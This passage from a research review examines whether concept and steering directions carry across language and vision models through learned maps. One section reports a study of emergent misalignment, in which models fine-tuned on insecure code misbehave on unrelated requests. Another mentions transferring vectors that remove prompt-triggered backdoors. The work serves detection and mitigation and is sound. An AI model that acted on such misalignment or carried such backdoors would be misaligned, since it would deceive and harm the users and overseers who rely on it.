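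The two models correspond perfectly in both cases. A map between models can therefore fail because of the data researchers used to fit it, even when the models represent the concept in the same way.

The measured scores fit this account. With the general map, average coverage was 0.58 for the ARC direction and 0.64 for the TruthfulQA direction, and task prompts raised it to 0.83 and 0.93. With school mathematics alone, it was about 0.3 for both. Across all pairs and maps, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 on ARC, 0.68 on TruthfulQA and 0.45 on sentiment. Most of this correlation comes from differences between maps. Among pairs that used the same kind of map, coverage hardly predicted which would do better on TruthfulQA or sentiment. Coverage is useful for judging whether there is enough data, but usually not for finding which models correspond well.

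Fitting the map on questions about the right topic isn't enough. The general data already included 600 ARC questions, but without candidate answers, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. A nonlinear map didn't solve the problem either. Fitted on the general data, it recovered 27% on ARC and 74% on TruthfulQA, much like the linear map.

Predictions of the vectors themselves show the same limit. The researchers measured these with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. Maps fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain, but −1.94 on the other eight domains. A map fitted on all nine reached 0.47. Maps fitted on eight domains still scored −0.62 on the ninth, so variety alone didn't help much. Some of the same researchers had earlier reported that maps between models fail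 across domains, and these results suggest that those maps failed because they had to extrapolate too far.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, project every model's vectors into one set of shared coordinates defined by anchors, so each pair of models doesn't need its own map. This should make it easier to add new models, but a direction along which the anchors don't vary would presumably be lost too.

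### Maps between VLMs

The coverage account suggests a problem for VLMs, though this inference is untested. Suppose researchers fit a map between two VLMs on images of coloured squares that vary in colour and position, but not in depth, occlusion or clutter. A direction that a model uses on photographs may lie partly along features that don't vary in these images. The map would then lose that part, and the researchers might conclude that the second model lacks the mechanism.

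Kang and colleagues' spatial IDs would be well suited to testing this. They are found at the names of objects, which can be matched across models by giving both the same question, whereas visual tokens are hard to pair when models divide images into different grids. Researchers could fit one map on plain constructed scenes and another on those scenes plus unlabelled photographs, then use each map to transfer spatial IDs and steer the target model on COCO-spatial. If the second map worked much better, the first map's failure would be due to its data. If both maps failed but the target's own spatial IDs worked, it would be more likely that the models represent location differently.

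*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a similar design for emotions. The researchers fit one map between VLMs on 3,000 photographs of neutral faces and another on 3,000 general photographs from ImageNet, then carry emotion directions between the models. The neutral faces should cover variation between faces, but not necessarily differences between expressions.

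These maps are rotations, so they preserve the length of every vector, whereas a ridge map shrinks directions that its data don't cover. With poor coverage, a rotation could therefore produce a strong vector that points the wrong way, and its length wouldn't reveal the error. Random directions carried through the same map would be a useful control, as would a comparison with the target model's own direction.

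### When carried directions fail to steer

Steering is a harder test than reading because the carried vector has to change the target model's behavior. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) found effects that looked like transfer but weren't specific to the carried direction.

The study concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated requests. Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and computed each model's misalignment direction as the average vector after training minus the average vector before. Syed then tested whether subtracting this direction led to fewer responses, across 115 prompts, that contained code or references to insecure code.

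This worked well within a model. Llama's count fell from 83 to 32 when Syed subtracted Llama's own direction. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect in Llama, Qwen or Ministral, but in Gemma the effect depended on which random vector Syed used.

Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions from one model to another. In six of the 12 ordered pairs of models, the count changed little or not at all. The table shows the other six. A control failed if it had at least half the effect of the carried direction.

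| Source and target | Count before | Count after | Failed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random; wrong layer or source |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | All three |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | All three |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random; perpendicular |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | All three |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | All three |

The random-vector control failed in every case, so these results are not evidence that the models share a misalignment direction. The targets are the three models in which random vectors as long as the model's own direction had almost no effect. Random vectors as long as the carried directions did have an effect, so the carried directions were presumably longer, perhaps long enough that almost any vector of that length would disrupt the model. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by giving native, carried and control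 directions the same length.

The data used to fit the map could also explain the result. Syed used only 115 prompts, compared with at least 5,400 for the general map. If Syed also used only vectors from before the training on insecure code, the map had no examples of the change it was supposed to carry. A fairer test of whether the direction transfers would use more prompts, vectors from before and after training, and equal lengths.

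Transfer may also depend on model size. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal (2026) found that steering across architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters, but less well in smaller ones. In their own steering test, Armstrong and colleagues added a direction for refusing requests. They recovered 54% of the native effect with the general map and 102% with task prompts, including at least 97% in each of the two smallest targets. But small models were less reliable as *sources* of the ARC direction. Even with task prompts, recovery from the two smallest sources ranged from −25% to 89%, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters reached 86% or more. A small model's correctness direction may be too poor to be worth transferring, since neither of these models gained much from its own direction on ARC.

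### Other transfers between language models

Other studies have had more success with steering. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors that remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained their maps on data from the task itself, so coverage should have been good.

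In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a learned map to carry probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes. One set of steering vectors found in Gemma-2-2B made Gemma-2-9B respond in another language. They also carried over sparse autoencoders, which needed further training in the larger model. Starting from a carried autoencoder could halve the compute needed for training, so the map preserved much of the structure.

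*VERS* (2026) used learned maps to carry a direction that shortens a reasoning model's output from a model with 1.7 billion parameters to three larger ones. The carried direction cut token use by 30 to 35%. Random directions carried through the same maps made the output 3 to 7% longer, which is good evidence that the effect was specific to the direction. The carried direction also saved more tokens than one built in each larger model by subtracting averages. However, the researchers tuned the steering strength for each target model. The larger models also answered almost all the questions correctly before steering, so the test can't show whether the shorter reasoning would be good enough for harder problems.

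*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) converts a steering vector v into Av + p, where p is the map's constant term. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so a constant added to both should cancel. Including p adds the same offset to every carried vector. Carrying a random direction the same way would show how much of the effect comes from the offset.

Probes and steering vectors also require different rules, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. Researchers can multiply a steering vector by the map from source to target. To use a source's probe on the target, they have to translate the target's vector back to the source and apply the probe there. This gives the rule

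w(target) = Mᵀw(source)

where M is the map from target to source. For a rotation, the two rules give the same vector, but for a ridge map they generally don't. A direction that reads a property well in the target may therefore be a poor choice for steering, and a failure in one role doesn't establish a failure in the other.

### Features matched across vision models

Researchers have also looked for correspondences between vision models without fitting a map. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares individual units in eight models. Five of the models encode images, including CLIP and a supervised classifier, and three generate images.

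The method starts with 1,600 images from one of the generators. Each unit in a vision model produces a map of how strongly it responds at each place in an image. The researchers correlated these maps between the generator and an encoder, across all images and places. They kept a pair of units only if each was among the other's five closest matches, and combined pairs that shared a unit in the generator. This typically gave about 50 concepts common to all the models in a comparison, such as a person's head, a fish, the colour red or the outline of an object.

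The researchers found the matches using generated images, but they also tested them on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet. They searched for the input that would make a generator reproduce each photograph. In one version, they also required the generator's matched units to respond as the encoders' units did to the photograph. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, which means roughly 28% less squared error. A measure of structural similarity rose from 0.340 to 0.365.

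The matches therefore seem to be useful on photographs, although the gains are modest. But any extra information about a photograph's layout might help the generator reproduce it, so a comparison with randomly paired units from the same layers would show how much the matching itself contributes. The experiment also doesn't test whether the encoders use their matched units in the same way, because the researchers intervened only on the generators.

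*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extends the search to models of different sizes, including language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its vision comparisons include an image-generating model and a version of CLIP. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for shared directions instead of shared units. It adapts sparse autoencoders to find concepts that recur across vision models, without starting from a list of concepts. This is a better fit for models that spread a concept over many units, because the Rosetta method could miss such a concept.

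Testing whether a shared feature has the same effect in two models requires intervening on it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a way to do this between language models and image classifiers, by fitting a rotation on one set of concepts and then using it to carry vectors for other concepts into the receiving model and steer it. One control is a rotation fitted after shuffling the pairs, so that the vector for "dog" in one model might be matched with the vector for "chair" in the other. If the correct rotation steers the classifier towards the intended class and the shuffled one doesn't, the effect depends on matching the concepts correctly, not on a general disturbance.
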